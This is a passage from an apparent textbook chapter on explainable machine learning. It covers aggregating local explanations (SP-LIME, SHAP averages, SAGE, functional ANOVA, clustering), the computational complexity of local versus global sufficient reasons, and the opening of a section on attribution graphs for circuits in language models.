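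## Building a global account from many local explanations

A bank that uses LIME or SHAP can explain each of its past decisions separately. The result is a table with a row for each applicant and a column for each feature. To turn this table into a global account, the bank can select a few rows for people to read, merge the explanations into one set of rules or patterns, average each column, or sort the rows into groups.

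### Selecting a few explanations to read

SP-LIME, an extension of LIME, looks for a set of inputs whose explanations together cover the important features. The user sets the size of this set, called the budget B, to the number of explanations she is willing to read.

1. **Explain.** Run LIME on many inputs. Let Wᵢⱼ be the size of the coefficient for feature j in the explanation of input i, ignoring its sign.
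2. **Score the features.** The importance of feature j is Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), which is high for features that matter in many explanations.
3. **Pick.** The coverage of a set of inputs is the sum of Iⱼ over all features that appear in at least one of their explanations. Starting with an empty set, add whichever input raises the coverage most, and repeat until there are B inputs.

Finding the best set would take too long for large tables, but this step-by-step method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

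"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, compared two classifiers of posts about atheism and Christianity. The first was right about 94.0% of the original test posts but only 57.3% of pages from other websites. The second, trained on cleaned text, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Online workers without training in machine learning read explanations of the classifiers' predictions for six documents and guessed which classifier would do better in the real world. They chose correctly more often when SP-LIME selected the documents than when the documents were chosen at random.

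Coverage depends on which features appear in the explanations, not on how the model uses them. In the worked model, score = x1 + 2·x2·x3, LIME gives all three features a nonzero coefficient for every applicant, so the first applicant picked covers all three and a second adds no coverage. If the first has a steady salary and wants fixed instalments, the reader learns that the salary raises that applicant's score. With a budget of one, the reader never sees the applicants whose salary lowers their score, and with a larger budget the reader sees them only by chance.

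### Merging explanations into one account

SP-LIME leaves readers to work out what the selected explanations have in common, while merging methods combine the explanations. *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) cites GLocalX, a 2021 method for tabular data, as an example. GLocalX starts with rules that each explain one decision and repeatedly merges the most similar ones. Rules with the same decision can become one broader rule, while rules that conflict have to become narrower.

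For the worked model, the eight applicants' sufficient reasons contain only four different rules:

- steady salary and fixed instalments: approve
- irregular earnings and flexible repayments: approve
- steady salary and flexible repayments: refuse
- irregular earnings and fixed instalments: refuse

Together the rules reproduce every decision. Merging them further would be a mistake because the two approval rules have no condition in common, so a rule that kept only their shared conditions would approve everyone. An algorithm that merges rules this way therefore has to check each merger against the model's decisions.

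L2GTX does something similar for time series, such as heart signals. An importance score for the 57th reading of a signal means little to most people, so the method describes each series by its rises, falls, peaks and troughs.

1. Make altered copies of a series, group similar events in them, and fit a weighted linear model that predicts the network's output from the number of events in each group. This is a local explanation much like LIME's.
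2. Merge similar groups of events across different series.
3. Score the merged groups with SP-LIME's importance formula.
4. Pick the series that cover the most important groups, as in SP-LIME.
5. Describe each covered group by the average and spread of its events' timing, length or height.

On one dataset, two networks distinguished Arabica from Robusta coffee by the beans' spectra. The summaries showed that both relied on roughly the same part of the spectrum. High peaks there counted towards Robusta, and a mix of lower peaks and troughs counted towards Arabica, which fits what chemists know about the two kinds of bean.

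Mekonnen and colleagues reported "global faithfulness" between about 0.50 and 0.83 for two types of network on six datasets, and found that it hardly changed when they merged the groups more aggressively. But this figure is the average fit (R²) of the local linear models for the selected series, and those models are fitted before any merging. Merging can affect the figure only by changing which series the algorithm selects, so its stability is not evidence that the merged summary is accurate. Testing the summary would require using it to predict the network's output for new series.

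### Averaging SHAP values

Averaging is much more common than selecting or merging. The usual global importance of feature j is the mean absolute SHAP value,

(1/N) · Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|,

where φᵢⱼ is the credit that feature j gets for person i's score. The absolute value is necessary because SHAP measures departures from the average score. When features are independent, each feature's signed credits average to zero.

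*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) made it practical to build a global account from local explanations on large datasets. It used an algorithm, now usually called TreeSHAP, that computes exact SHAP values for models built from decision trees, fast enough to explain every row. The paper's main example was a mortality model trained on a US health survey that examined people between 1971 and 1974. The data covered 79 features of 14,407 people, of whom 4,785 had died by 1992.

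Lundberg and colleagues compared a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values with a summary plot, which has one dot per person for each feature. The dot's position shows the feature's SHAP value for that person, and its colour shows the feature's own value, such as high or low blood pressure. For many medical tests, most dots lay near zero and a few formed a long tail. A bar chart can't distinguish such a feature from one that matters slightly for everybody. The long tails always pointed towards higher risk, which the researchers took to mean that there are many ways to die unusually early but few ways to live unusually long. This conclusion about people holds only if the model's predictions for these rare cases are right.

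They also plotted the SHAP values of a single feature against its own value. A blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk by different amounts for different people, and by more for those who had developed high blood pressure early in life. This vertical spread is a sign that the feature interacts with others. In the worked model, a steady salary would have dots at both +1 and −1, even though the partial dependence curve was flat.

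Medical papers often use these displays. *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction*, a study of children with sepsis, shows the bar chart and the dots side by side. *A multi-stage stacking framework for accurate and interpretable life expectancy modeling* adds up mean absolute values within groups such as health expenditure to set policy priorities. The values don't support that use, because they measure what moves the model's output, and changing health spending may have a different effect on how long people live.

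### How developers read the averages

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, examined how people use the standard ranking. They first interviewed ten machine learning developers who had experience with interpretability tools. All ten used rankings by mean absolute value somewhere in their work, and some already knew that the mean could hide rare but strong effects. The researchers then compared it with three other statistics:

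- **Range** is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values.
- **Typical range** is the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles, which leaves out the extremes.
- **Frequency in the top three** is the share of people for whom the feature has one of the three largest SHAP values, ignoring signs.

One of their models used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by mean absolute value but were in the top three for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower mean (0.43 compared with 0.73) but were in the top three for 34%. A reader of the usual chart would probably overestimate how often capital gains matter. Capital losses ranked eighth by mean but second by range, because a few people had very large losses.

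Seven of the ten developers took part in the main study. Each worked through a notebook with the usual ranking and plots of the individual SHAP values, then a second one that added the three new rankings. Both times they said what they thought the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-expert, and what they would do next to debug it. Five looked for features whose position differed between the rankings. One of the five traced the high rank of capital gains to outliers. Another noticed that some patients in a health dataset had a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an implausible value that suggests missing or wrong entries.

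The extra rankings also made participants less sure that they understood the model. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, because they thought the single ranking made people overconfident. But they didn't measure whether anyone's understanding became more accurate, and lower confidence is an improvement only if the earlier confidence was misplaced. Everyone saw the usual ranking first, so some of the change could come from having a second look. Participants also worried about the time it would take to compare four rankings. With seven experienced users and two datasets, the study gives better evidence of how people might use several summaries than of how much they would gain.

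### What SHAP averages lose

All four statistics fail in the worked model. An applicant's SHAP values are x1 for employment and x2·x3 for both income and loan type, so each feature gets +1 for half the applicants and −1 for the other half. The mean absolute values are (1, 1, 1), and the other statistics also tie. Any statistic computed from one column at a time rates the three features equally, even though employment never affects a decision.

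Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply the Shapley formula to the model's error instead of its score. Their method is called SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance. The value of a set of features S is

v(S) = error when guessing the average for everyone − error when guessing from the features in S.

Suppose again that the true outcome equals the worked model's score, and that the error is the average squared difference.

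| Known features | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| employment | 1 |
| income, or loan type | 0 |
| employment and one of the other two | 1 |
| income and loan type | 4 |
| all three | 5 |

Employment always contributes 1. Income and loan type each contribute 4 if the other is already known and nothing otherwise, so each gets 2 on average. The SAGE values are (1, 2, 2), which add up to the full reduction of 5.

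SAGE also averages local explanations, in this case each person's SHAP values for the error. For an applicant with a score of 3, learning all the features reduces the squared error from 9 to 0, and the credits are (11/3, 8/3, 8/3). For an applicant with a score of 1, the error falls from 1 to 0 and the credits are (−5/3, 4/3, 4/3). Her short employment gets a negative credit because, by itself, it suggests a score of −1, which is further from 1 than the original guess of 0. Negative scores give the same credits as the corresponding positive scores, so the overall average is (1, 2, 2). So averaging doesn't have to hide the importance of an interaction if the local explanations are about the error.

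Explaining every person's error separately takes a lot of computation, so Covert and colleagues estimate the averages directly from random orderings of the features. They stop when the least certain estimate has a standard deviation below a chosen share, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates.

The separate explanations can still be useful for monitoring a model. Lundberg and colleagues tested this on a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, by swapping the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. They could not see the swap in the overall error, but the credits for one of the rooms changed clearly. Using the same method, they also found a real fault in the hospital's electronic records that nobody had noticed.

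SAGE values are defined using conditional filling-in, so two features that always agree get the same importance even if the model ignores one of them. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects to this and adds that most features end up with some importance, which makes the result hard to read. Covert and colleagues think credit for unused features may sometimes be desirable, but in practice their algorithm fills in missing features independently, as SHAP software usually does.

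*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against using global Shapley scores to choose which features to keep. In the worked model, income and loan type have the highest SAGE values, at 2 each, but neither reduces the error on its own. Employment alone reduces it by 1, so it would be the better choice if the bank could keep only one column.

### Splitting the model into main effects and interactions

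Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) explains why these summaries disagree. It writes any model with independent features as

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …,

where f₀ is the average score. The main effect fⱼ is how far the average score moves when one learns feature j. The interaction fⱼₖ is what one learns from features j and k together beyond their main effects, and larger groups of features follow the same pattern. Because these parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the score. The worked model has only two parts, the main effect x1 with a variance of 1 and the interaction 2·x2·x3 with a variance of 4.

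| Summary of the worked model | Employment | Income | Loan type | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SAGE | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Variance share of the main effect | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| SAGE divided by the variance | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Total variance share | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The interaction raises or lowers every score by 2 points. SHAP splits this equally between its two features, so each feature's share has an average size of 1. SAGE splits the variance, which is 4, so each feature gets 2. The difference grows with the number of features that interact. If m features share an interaction of size c, SHAP gives each of them c/m. The square of this is c²/m², but SAGE gives each feature c²/m. A ranking by mean absolute SHAP value can therefore place features that work through large interactions too low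 for finding which features explain the variation in the scores.

A feature's total variance share measures how much of the variation would remain unexplained if every other feature were known. It counts each interaction in full for every feature involved, so the shares can add up to more than 1. The main-effect share measures how much the feature explains alone. According to Palar and colleagues, engineers often begin with a global analysis of this kind to find the dominant variables, then use local attributions to study particular failures or designs.

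The same parts also determine local attributions and global curves. With independent features, the SHAP value of feature j is its main effect plus half of every pairwise interaction it takes part in, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. The feature's partial dependence curve is f₀ plus the main effect. The SHAP values alone or the curves alone are not generally enough to recover the parts.

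Lundberg and colleagues estimate something close to these parts for tree models. Their SHAP interaction values replace the list of credits for one prediction with a table whose diagonal contains main effects and whose other entries contain interactions. For the refused applicant (1, 1, −1), it looks like this:

| | Employment | Income | Loan type |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employment** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
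| **Income** | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Loan type** | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Each row adds up to the feature's ordinary SHAP value, so the local explanation is still (1, −1, −1). The table also shows that her income counts against her only in combination with the loan type. Plotting a feature's diagonal entry for everybody gives a curve of its main effect, and plotting an off-diagonal entry shows how that interaction varies over the population.

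In the mortality model, being male always raised the predicted risk, and the interaction values showed that the difference between men and women was largest at about age 60. In a second model, of kidney disease, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen was also high.

The table is exact for the worked model because the interaction involves only two features. If the score were x1·x2·x3, each feature's SHAP value at (1, 1, 1) would be ⅓, each pair's entry would be ¼, and each diagonal entry would be −⅙, even though the model has no main effects. So for models with interactions among three or more features, the diagonal isn't the main effect from functional ANOVA. A table for 79 features also covers 3,081 pairs, so people would still need some summary to decide which to look at.

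### Grouping similar explanations

Clustering local explanations can reveal that a model uses different methods for different inputs, which averaging the explanations would hide. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this for image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. They made a heatmap for each image, showing which pixels contributed to the classification, and grouped similar heatmaps so that a person could inspect a few groups instead of thousands of images. From one group, they found that a classifier recognised some pictures of horses by a source tag, a line of text printed on the photograph. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of the people around him.

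Test images from the same collection contain the same tags, so a good test score wouldn't expose this fault. The algorithm only produces groups, and a person has to notice that one of them is suspicious. That person can then test the suspicion by erasing the tag or pasting it onto a picture of something else.

Lundberg and colleagues grouped the people in the mortality data by their SHAP values. Ordinary clustering compares features in different units, such as weight and age, and gives irrelevant features as much influence as important ones. SHAP values are all in the units of the model's output, and they are near zero for features that don't affect the prediction. The people in each group had similar risks for similar reasons.

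Applicants with opposite feature values can still have similar SHAP values. In the worked model, an applicant with long employment, a steady salary and fixed instalments has the SHAP values (1, 1, 1), and so does an applicant with long employment, irregular earnings and flexible repayments. Clustering by SHAP values puts them in the same group, although advice to switch to flexible repayments would be harmless to the second applicant and would lose the first her loan.

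### Regional explanations between the two

R-LOCO, a regional method by Amoukou and Brunel, falls between local and global explanation. It groups observations that show similar increases in error when each feature is left out, and uses each group's average increases to explain all its members. A new input gets the explanation of the group whose members are closest to it on average. Such averages are attractive partly because their statistical theory is better understood than that of local attributions.

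This is a global importance measure called LOCO ("leave out covariates") when all the data form one group, and a purely local explanation when each observation is its own group.

The main test used models in which a switch determines which features are active, like the one that misled LIME. In the simplest model, R-LOCO's two highest-ranked features were the active ones 97% of the time, compared with 53% for LIME, 50% for the global measure and 41% for SHAP. When the active features interacted, R-LOCO fell to 67%, while the others scored between 44% and 50%. Like the earlier criticisms of LIME and SHAP, the test counts any credit for an inactive feature as an error. It also favours a method that looks for regions, because the test models consist of regions.

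On two real datasets, Amoukou and Brunel set the features that each method ranked highest to zero and measured how much worse the predictions became. On a diabetes dataset, predictions worsened most with R-LOCO's choices. On Californian housing data, R-LOCO was best at finding the top three features, but another regional method did slightly better after that. Clustering SHAP values and averaging them within groups did no better than using each case's own SHAP values. The test probably favors R-LOCO over SHAP, because R-LOCO also defines a feature's importance by the accuracy lost without it.

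R-LOCO misses the split by loan type that turns the worked model into two additive formulas. Leaving out employment raises the squared error by 1 for every applicant, and leaving out either income or loan type raises it by 4. Dividing these increases by the variance of 5 gives the total variance shares, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Because the increases are the same for every applicant, R-LOCO finds a single group, and its regional explanation is the global one.

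Amoukou and Brunel describe this kind of failure themselves, using a model whose score is x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when it is negative. They suggest also recording whether the prediction rises or falls when a feature is missing, and claim that this separates the two cases, but it doesn't if x2 is equally likely to be positive or negative. For example, the score is 0.5 both for an input with x1 positive and x2 = 0.5 and for one with x1 negative and x2 = −0.5. Leaving out either feature gives a prediction of 0 for both inputs, so all their recorded values are identical.

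Individual conditional expectation curves do separate them, because they show how a prediction changes when a feature changes. Grouping the applicants in the worked model by whether their income curve rises or falls reveals the split by loan type.

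## How hard each kind of explanation is to compute

For explanations that consist of reasons, researchers have proved that a global explanation is sometimes easier to find than a local one, even though it covers more inputs.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values alone determine the decision. A contrastive reason is a set of features for which changing the values can flip the decision while the other features stay the same. The counterfactuals described earlier are the smallest contrastive reasons, if we measure a change by how many features it alters.

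Let f(x) be the decision for input x, and let (x_S; z_rest) be the input that takes the features in the set S from x and all others from z. Both kinds of reason have a local and a global version:

| | Local, for one input x | Global |
|---|---|---|
| S is a sufficient reason | for every z, f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) | for every x and every z, f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) |
| S is a contrastive reason | for some z, f(z_S; x_rest) ≠ f(x) | for every x there is a z with f(z_S; x_rest) ≠ f(x) |

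If S is a global sufficient reason, any two people who agree on the features in S get the same decision.

In a committee of three, each member votes +1 or −1 and the majority decides. If the votes are (1, 1, 1), any two of them settle the result, so there are three smallest local sufficient reasons. The only global sufficient reason contains all three votes, because each member decides the result when the other two disagree.

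In the worked model, income and loan type together are the smallest sufficient reason for every applicant, and also the smallest global one. Changing either one flips the decision for any applicant, so each is a contrastive reason by itself, both locally and globally.

### Why there is only one smallest global reason

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* proves that a set of features S is a global sufficient reason exactly when it shares at least one feature with every local contrastive reason of every input. If S shares no feature with some contrastive reason, changing the features in that reason can flip the decision while S stays fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if fixing S does not guarantee the decision for some input, changing the features outside S can flip it, so those features form a contrastive reason that shares no feature with S.

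The smallest global sufficient reason is unique. If changing several features flips a decision, then changing them one at a time must flip it at some step. The feature changed at that step can flip a decision by itself, so every global sufficient reason must contain it. The smallest global sufficient reason therefore consists of exactly the features that can flip the decision by themselves for at least one input.

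The number of local reasons can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If a committee of 21 decides by majority and the vote is unanimous, any 11 votes are enough to settle the result, so there are 352,716 smallest local reasons. The global reason is again the full set of votes.

The same difference appears when the search for a reason starts with all the features and drops each one in turn if the rest still suffice. The order matters for a local reason but not for a global one. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) gives an example in which the model outputs yes if x1 is true, or if x2 and x3 are both true. When all three are true, x1 is a sufficient reason by itself. But if the search drops x1 first, it must keep both x2 and x3.

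Uniqueness also depends on treating every combination of feature values as possible. In the earlier bank example, two columns record income type and always agree. If only real applicants counted, either column would be enough, so there would be two smallest global reasons. The formal definition also includes cases where the columns disagree, so it requires both columns if the disagreement can change the model's decision.

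### The search for a smallest reason

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed comparing models by how hard it is to compute explanations of them. They don't claim that this is the right notion of interpretability, only that it can test common beliefs, such as that linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. One of their questions is whether a decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features. The answers fall into four classes of difficulty:

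- **Polynomial time:** the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which is usually manageable.
- **NP-complete:** if the answer is yes, a suitable example proves it quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Most computer scientists believe that there is none.
- **coNP-complete:** if the answer is no, a suitable counterexample proves it quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm every yes.
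- **Σ₂ᴾ-complete:** even checking a proposed example can be a coNP-complete problem. Most computer scientists believe that this class is harder than the other three.

Barceló and colleagues established the local results below, and *Local vs. Global Interpretability* added the global ones.

| Model | Smallest local sufficient reason | Smallest global sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial | coNP-complete |
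| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

For linear models the global problem is harder, and for the other two the local problem is.

A linear model is easy to explain locally because each feature contributes a known amount to the applicant's score. To explain an approval, one calculates how far each feature would lower the score if it took its worst value. One then keeps features, starting with those that would lower the score most, until the rest together could not bring it below the threshold.

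A global reason has to work for all applicants, and its features can add up to very many different totals. Suppose every feature is 0 or 1, three features have weights of 3, 5 and 8, and a fourth has a weight of ½. If the threshold is 11¼, the fourth feature matters only when the others add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. If the threshold is 10¼, it never matters, because no combination of the others adds up to 10. Deciding whether some numbers on a list add up to a given target is an NP-complete problem called subset sum, and the proof of the global result converts subset sum into a question about a linear model in this way.

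Subset sum is hard only when the numbers are very large, though. A credit scorecard with 20 yes-or-no features, each worth a whole number of points up to 100, has at most 2,001 possible totals, and a computer can list them almost instantly. The result therefore matters little for ordinary scorecards.

For decision trees, one can test whether a set of features is a global reason by comparing every leaf that approves with every leaf that refuses. The set fails if, for some pair, the paths to the two leaves never require different values for a feature in the set, because two applicants can then agree on the whole set and still get different decisions. A tree with 1,000 leaves has at most 250,000 such pairs. The smallest global reason is unique, so one can find it by trying to drop each feature once. Testing a local reason is also quick, but there can be exponentially many candidates, and no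 known method always finds the smallest without searching through a great many of them.

For neural networks, even testing one set of features is coNP-complete, both locally and globally. The global search needs only one test per feature, while the local search may need exponentially many. Network verification programs can run the global tests, though each may take a long time. Adding hidden layers to a linear model therefore moves the local problem from the easiest of these classes to the hardest, but leaves the global problem in the same class.

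These comparisons depend on wanting the *smallest* reason. To find a local reason that just has no unnecessary features, one can test each feature once and drop it if it isn't needed, which takes polynomial time for a decision tree. An applicant who wants to know why she was refused may well be satisfied with such a reason, even if a shorter one exists.

The difference in difficulty between local and global explanations also depends on the question. To learn whether a yes-or-no feature is necessary for a network's decision about one applicant, one can change the feature and see whether the decision changes. Learning whether it is necessary for every applicant is coNP-complete. Counting how many inputs keep the same decision when some features are fixed is equally hard locally and globally. This count takes polynomial time for trees but is #P-complete for linear models and networks, and most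 researchers believe #P-complete problems are harder than coNP-complete ones. This is one reason anchors estimate their precision from samples.

All these results concern the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to explain than its class suggests.

### Reasons that hold most of the time

A strict global reason must include every feature that can change a decision. Bassan and colleagues object that such a reason may include almost every feature. For example, in a linear model with continuous features, any feature with a nonzero weight can change the decision for an applicant who is close enough to the threshold.

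They therefore use a probabilistic definition. A set S is a local δ-sufficient reason for x if

Pr[ f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ] ≥ δ,

where z is a random input that agrees with x on S. This probability resembles the precision of an anchor. For a global δ-sufficient reason, the average of this probability over all inputs x must be at least δ. In other words, two random people who agree on S must get the same decision with probability at least δ.

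In the committee of three, with random votes, this probability is ½ if S is empty, ⅝ if it contains one vote, ¾ if it contains two and 1 if it contains all three. If δ is ¾, any two votes are enough, so there are three smallest global reasons rather than one. Bassan and colleagues prove that larger models can have exponentially many.

In return, the global problem gains a property that the local one lacks, which is that adding a feature never lowers the probability. Suppose that 90% of the bank's applicants have irregular earnings and, independently, 90% want flexible repayments. The worked model then approves 82% of them. Consider an approved applicant with a steady salary who wants fixed instalments:

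| Features in S | Local, for this applicant | Global |
|---|---|---|
| none | 82% | 70% |
| income | 10% | 82% |
| loan type | 10% | 82% |
| income and loan type | 100% | 100% |

If δ is 80%, a local search that starts with both features can't drop either one, because the probability would fall to 10%. The search therefore keeps both, even though the empty set reaches 82% and would be enough.

The global probability avoids this because it measures how uniform the decisions are within groups. If a share p of a group gets approved, two random members get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Dividing the group by another feature never lowers this probability on average, because the curve p² + (1 − p)² bends upwards. A search that drops features one at a time therefore always ends with a global reason that contains no unnecessary feature.

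Bassan and colleagues show that this search takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. It also takes polynomial time for any model that is quick to evaluate, including a neural network, if only the inputs in a fixed dataset count. Even under these assumptions, the corresponding local problems are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

Finding the smallest δ-sufficient reason is harder, but a greedy algorithm can approximate it by starting with no features and repeatedly adding the one that helps most. On a fixed dataset with independent features, the global reason it finds is provably larger than the smallest by at most a constant factor. For contrastive reasons, the factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of rows. No such guarantee is possible for local reasons unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time solution.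 The columns of a real table are rarely independent, which limits how often the guarantee applies in practice.

### Beyond the rows of a dataset

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object that a dataset with many features covers only a negligible part of the input space. Thirty yes-or-no features allow over a billion possible inputs, and a table of 1,000 applicants contains at most about one in a million of them. If the features are independent and evenly split, grouping the applicants by almost any 20 of them would leave nearly every applicant alone in a group. A group of one can contain only one decision, so the 20 features would look like an almost perfect global reason even if the model ignored them all.

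Koriche and Bounia instead generate new inputs by drawing each feature independently, and ask the model for its decision on them. The user sets a limit of k features, and their algorithm looks for the set of that size that best settles the decision. It relies on writing the decision, coded as +1 or −1, as a sum of separate effects and interactions, much as functional ANOVA does for the score. For the committee of three,

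f = ½·x1 + ½·x2 + ½·x3 − ½·x1·x2·x3.

The squared coefficients always add up to 1. If W is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that use only features in K, including any constant term, then two random inputs that agree on K get different decisions with probability (1 − W)/2. For two votes, W is ¼ + ¼ = ½, so the decisions differ with probability ¼ and match with probability ¾, as above.

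The algorithm has three steps:

1. **Find the large terms.** Sort the possible terms into groups and estimate the total squared weight of each from the model's decisions on pairs of inputs. Discard groups with little weight, divide the rest into smaller groups and repeat. Since the weights add up to 1, only a few groups can be large at any stage.
2. **Discard weak features.** Keep only the features that have enough weight in terms of at most k features.
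3. **Compare sets.** Try every set of up to k of the remaining features, and choose the one with the largest W.

The result's rate of disagreement is within ε of the lowest possible for k features, with a probability that the user chooses. This guarantee requires many samples, and when the features are yes-or-no, the number roughly quadruples each time k increases by one.

Koriche and Bounia compared this algorithm with a greedy one that adds the most helpful feature at each step, using artificial models with a hidden interaction. One of these models is equivalent to a bank that approves all existing customers and applies the worked model's rule to everyone else. Knowing who is a customer lowers the rate of disagreement from ⅜ to ¼. Adding either income or loan type alone doesn't lower it further, so the greedy algorithm stops, although adding both would lower it to zero. In versions of this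 test that allowed three or more features, the greedy algorithm ended at ¼ in 28 of 30 runs. Koriche and Bounia's algorithm found the right set in all 40 of its runs.

They designed these models to make greedy selection fail, and the comparison doesn't apply to every method Bassan and colleagues propose. A search that starts with all the features and drops them one at a time would succeed on the worked model, because it can discard employment without losing anything and would then keep the other two features.

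On real data the difference was much smaller. Koriche and Bounia trained neural networks on nine datasets with 8 to 20 features, all converted to yes-or-no form, and looked for sets of one to five features. Their algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the greedy one. When the greedy algorithm missed the best set, its rate of disagreement was at most 0.018 above the best possible. The greedy algorithm also finished in a fraction of a second, while theirs took 4 to 41 minutes for five features on the datasets with times reported in the main comparison.

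The guarantee was weak in these tests. Koriche and Bounia set ε to 0.35, although the rate of disagreement can never exceed 0.5, and they used a hundredth of the samples that the proof requires. The results were far better than guaranteed, which is evidence that the algorithm works on small tables, but the proof does little to explain why. With about 60 features, a run took several hours and no feature passed the second step.

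Drawing features independently also brings back the problem of inputs that never occur. For a network trained on the COMPAS data, the best three features were whether a defendant was over 31, whether he had more than two previous offences, and whether he was in the age category "less than 25". Some of the generated defendants must therefore have been both over 31 and under 25. Independent sampling covers the whole input space, which a dataset of real people is too small to do, but it includes people who can't exist. Koriche and Bounia say the next step is to model how features depend on one another.

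### Which features matter, but not how

The global reason for the worked model's decision is "income and loan type". Another bank that approved only applicants whose income and loan type *don't* match would make the opposite decision about every applicant, but have the same global reason. Koriche and Bounia make the same point about their explanations, which are sets of features, not rules.

A strict global reason is most informative about the features it leaves out. If it omits a protected characteristic such as sex, changing that characteristic alone can never change a decision. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* notes that some researchers define an unbiased classifier this way. Under this definition, another feature could still reveal the applicant's sex.

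Other definitions of a global reason include the feature values. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes global necessary reasons, which are combinations of values that distinguish one class from the others. These reasons apply to every member of the class, so they can't describe approval in the worked model, where the approved applicants share no feature value.

Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, call a partial list of feature values a global explanation if it guarantees a particular decision for every input that matches it. The anchor "steady salary and fixed instalments" is such an explanation for approval. It shows how these features affect the decision, but covers only some of the approved applicants. Ordyniak and colleagues also found that some explanations are harder to compute for unordered sets of if-then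 rules than for decision trees, although people usually consider both readable.

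## One prompt or the whole network: circuits in language models

Attributions and sufficient reasons link a model's output to its input. For a language model, a list of the most important input words doesn't explain how the model got from a question to an answer, so researchers also look for circuits inside the model. They can trace the steps behind one output or try to describe what the network's parts do on every text. So far they have had much more success with single outputs.

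### What a language model computes

A language model takes a text and computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, then turns the scores into probabilities. Inside the model, each token of the text has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which the layers update one after another. A typical layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention part consists of several heads, which copy information from earlier tokens. Each head's attention pattern determines how much it copies from each token. The MLP then processes every token separately. Both parts add their results to the residual stream, so later layers can use them.

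An MLP is made of units called neurons, but one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. An internal feature is a learned direction or unit that ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas. Its activity is zero for most tokens.

### Attribution graphs, step by step

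Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way to trace the circuit behind one output. The result is an attribution graph.

1. **Train a readable replacement.** A second network, the cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the output of every MLP in the model. It does this with millions of internal features, and a penalty in training keeps most of them inactive at any one time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
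2. **Freeze the prompt.** The researchers run the original model on one prompt, record its attention patterns and hold them fixed. They do the same with the factors that the model uses to rescale its numbers. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, so the replacement now reproduces the model's output for this prompt exactly.
3. **Trace influence back from the output.** With everything else frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum. Feature s contributes aₛ·wₛₜ to feature t, where aₛ is the activity of s and wₛₜ is the combined weight of the direct paths from s to t. The graph has a node for every prompt token, active feature, error term and likely output, and an arrow for every contribution.
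4. **Prune.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To find the important nodes, one ignores signs and converts the arrows into each node to shares that add up to 1. A node's influence is the product of the shares along a path to the output, added up over all such paths. Keeping the nodes with about 80% of the influence usually removes nine nodes out of ten.
5. **Label and group.** Researchers look at texts that activate each remaining feature, give it a name, and group features that play a similar role.

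A well-known example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should continue with "Austin". The model may have memorised a link between the two cities, or it may first work out that Dallas is in Texas. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, describe the circuit for such questions as two steps, from city to state and from state to capital. Their graph for this prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 42 features after heavy pruning.

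Suppose in a much simpler graph "Austin" gets a contribution of 6 from the Texas features, 3 directly from the word "capital" and 1 from an error term. The Texas features get 4 from "Dallas" and 1 from another error term. "Dallas" then has an influence of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 on the answer, and "capital" has 0.3. The remaining 0.22 comes from the error terms, which have no incoming arrows, so nobody can trace it further.

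### How well the graphs match the model

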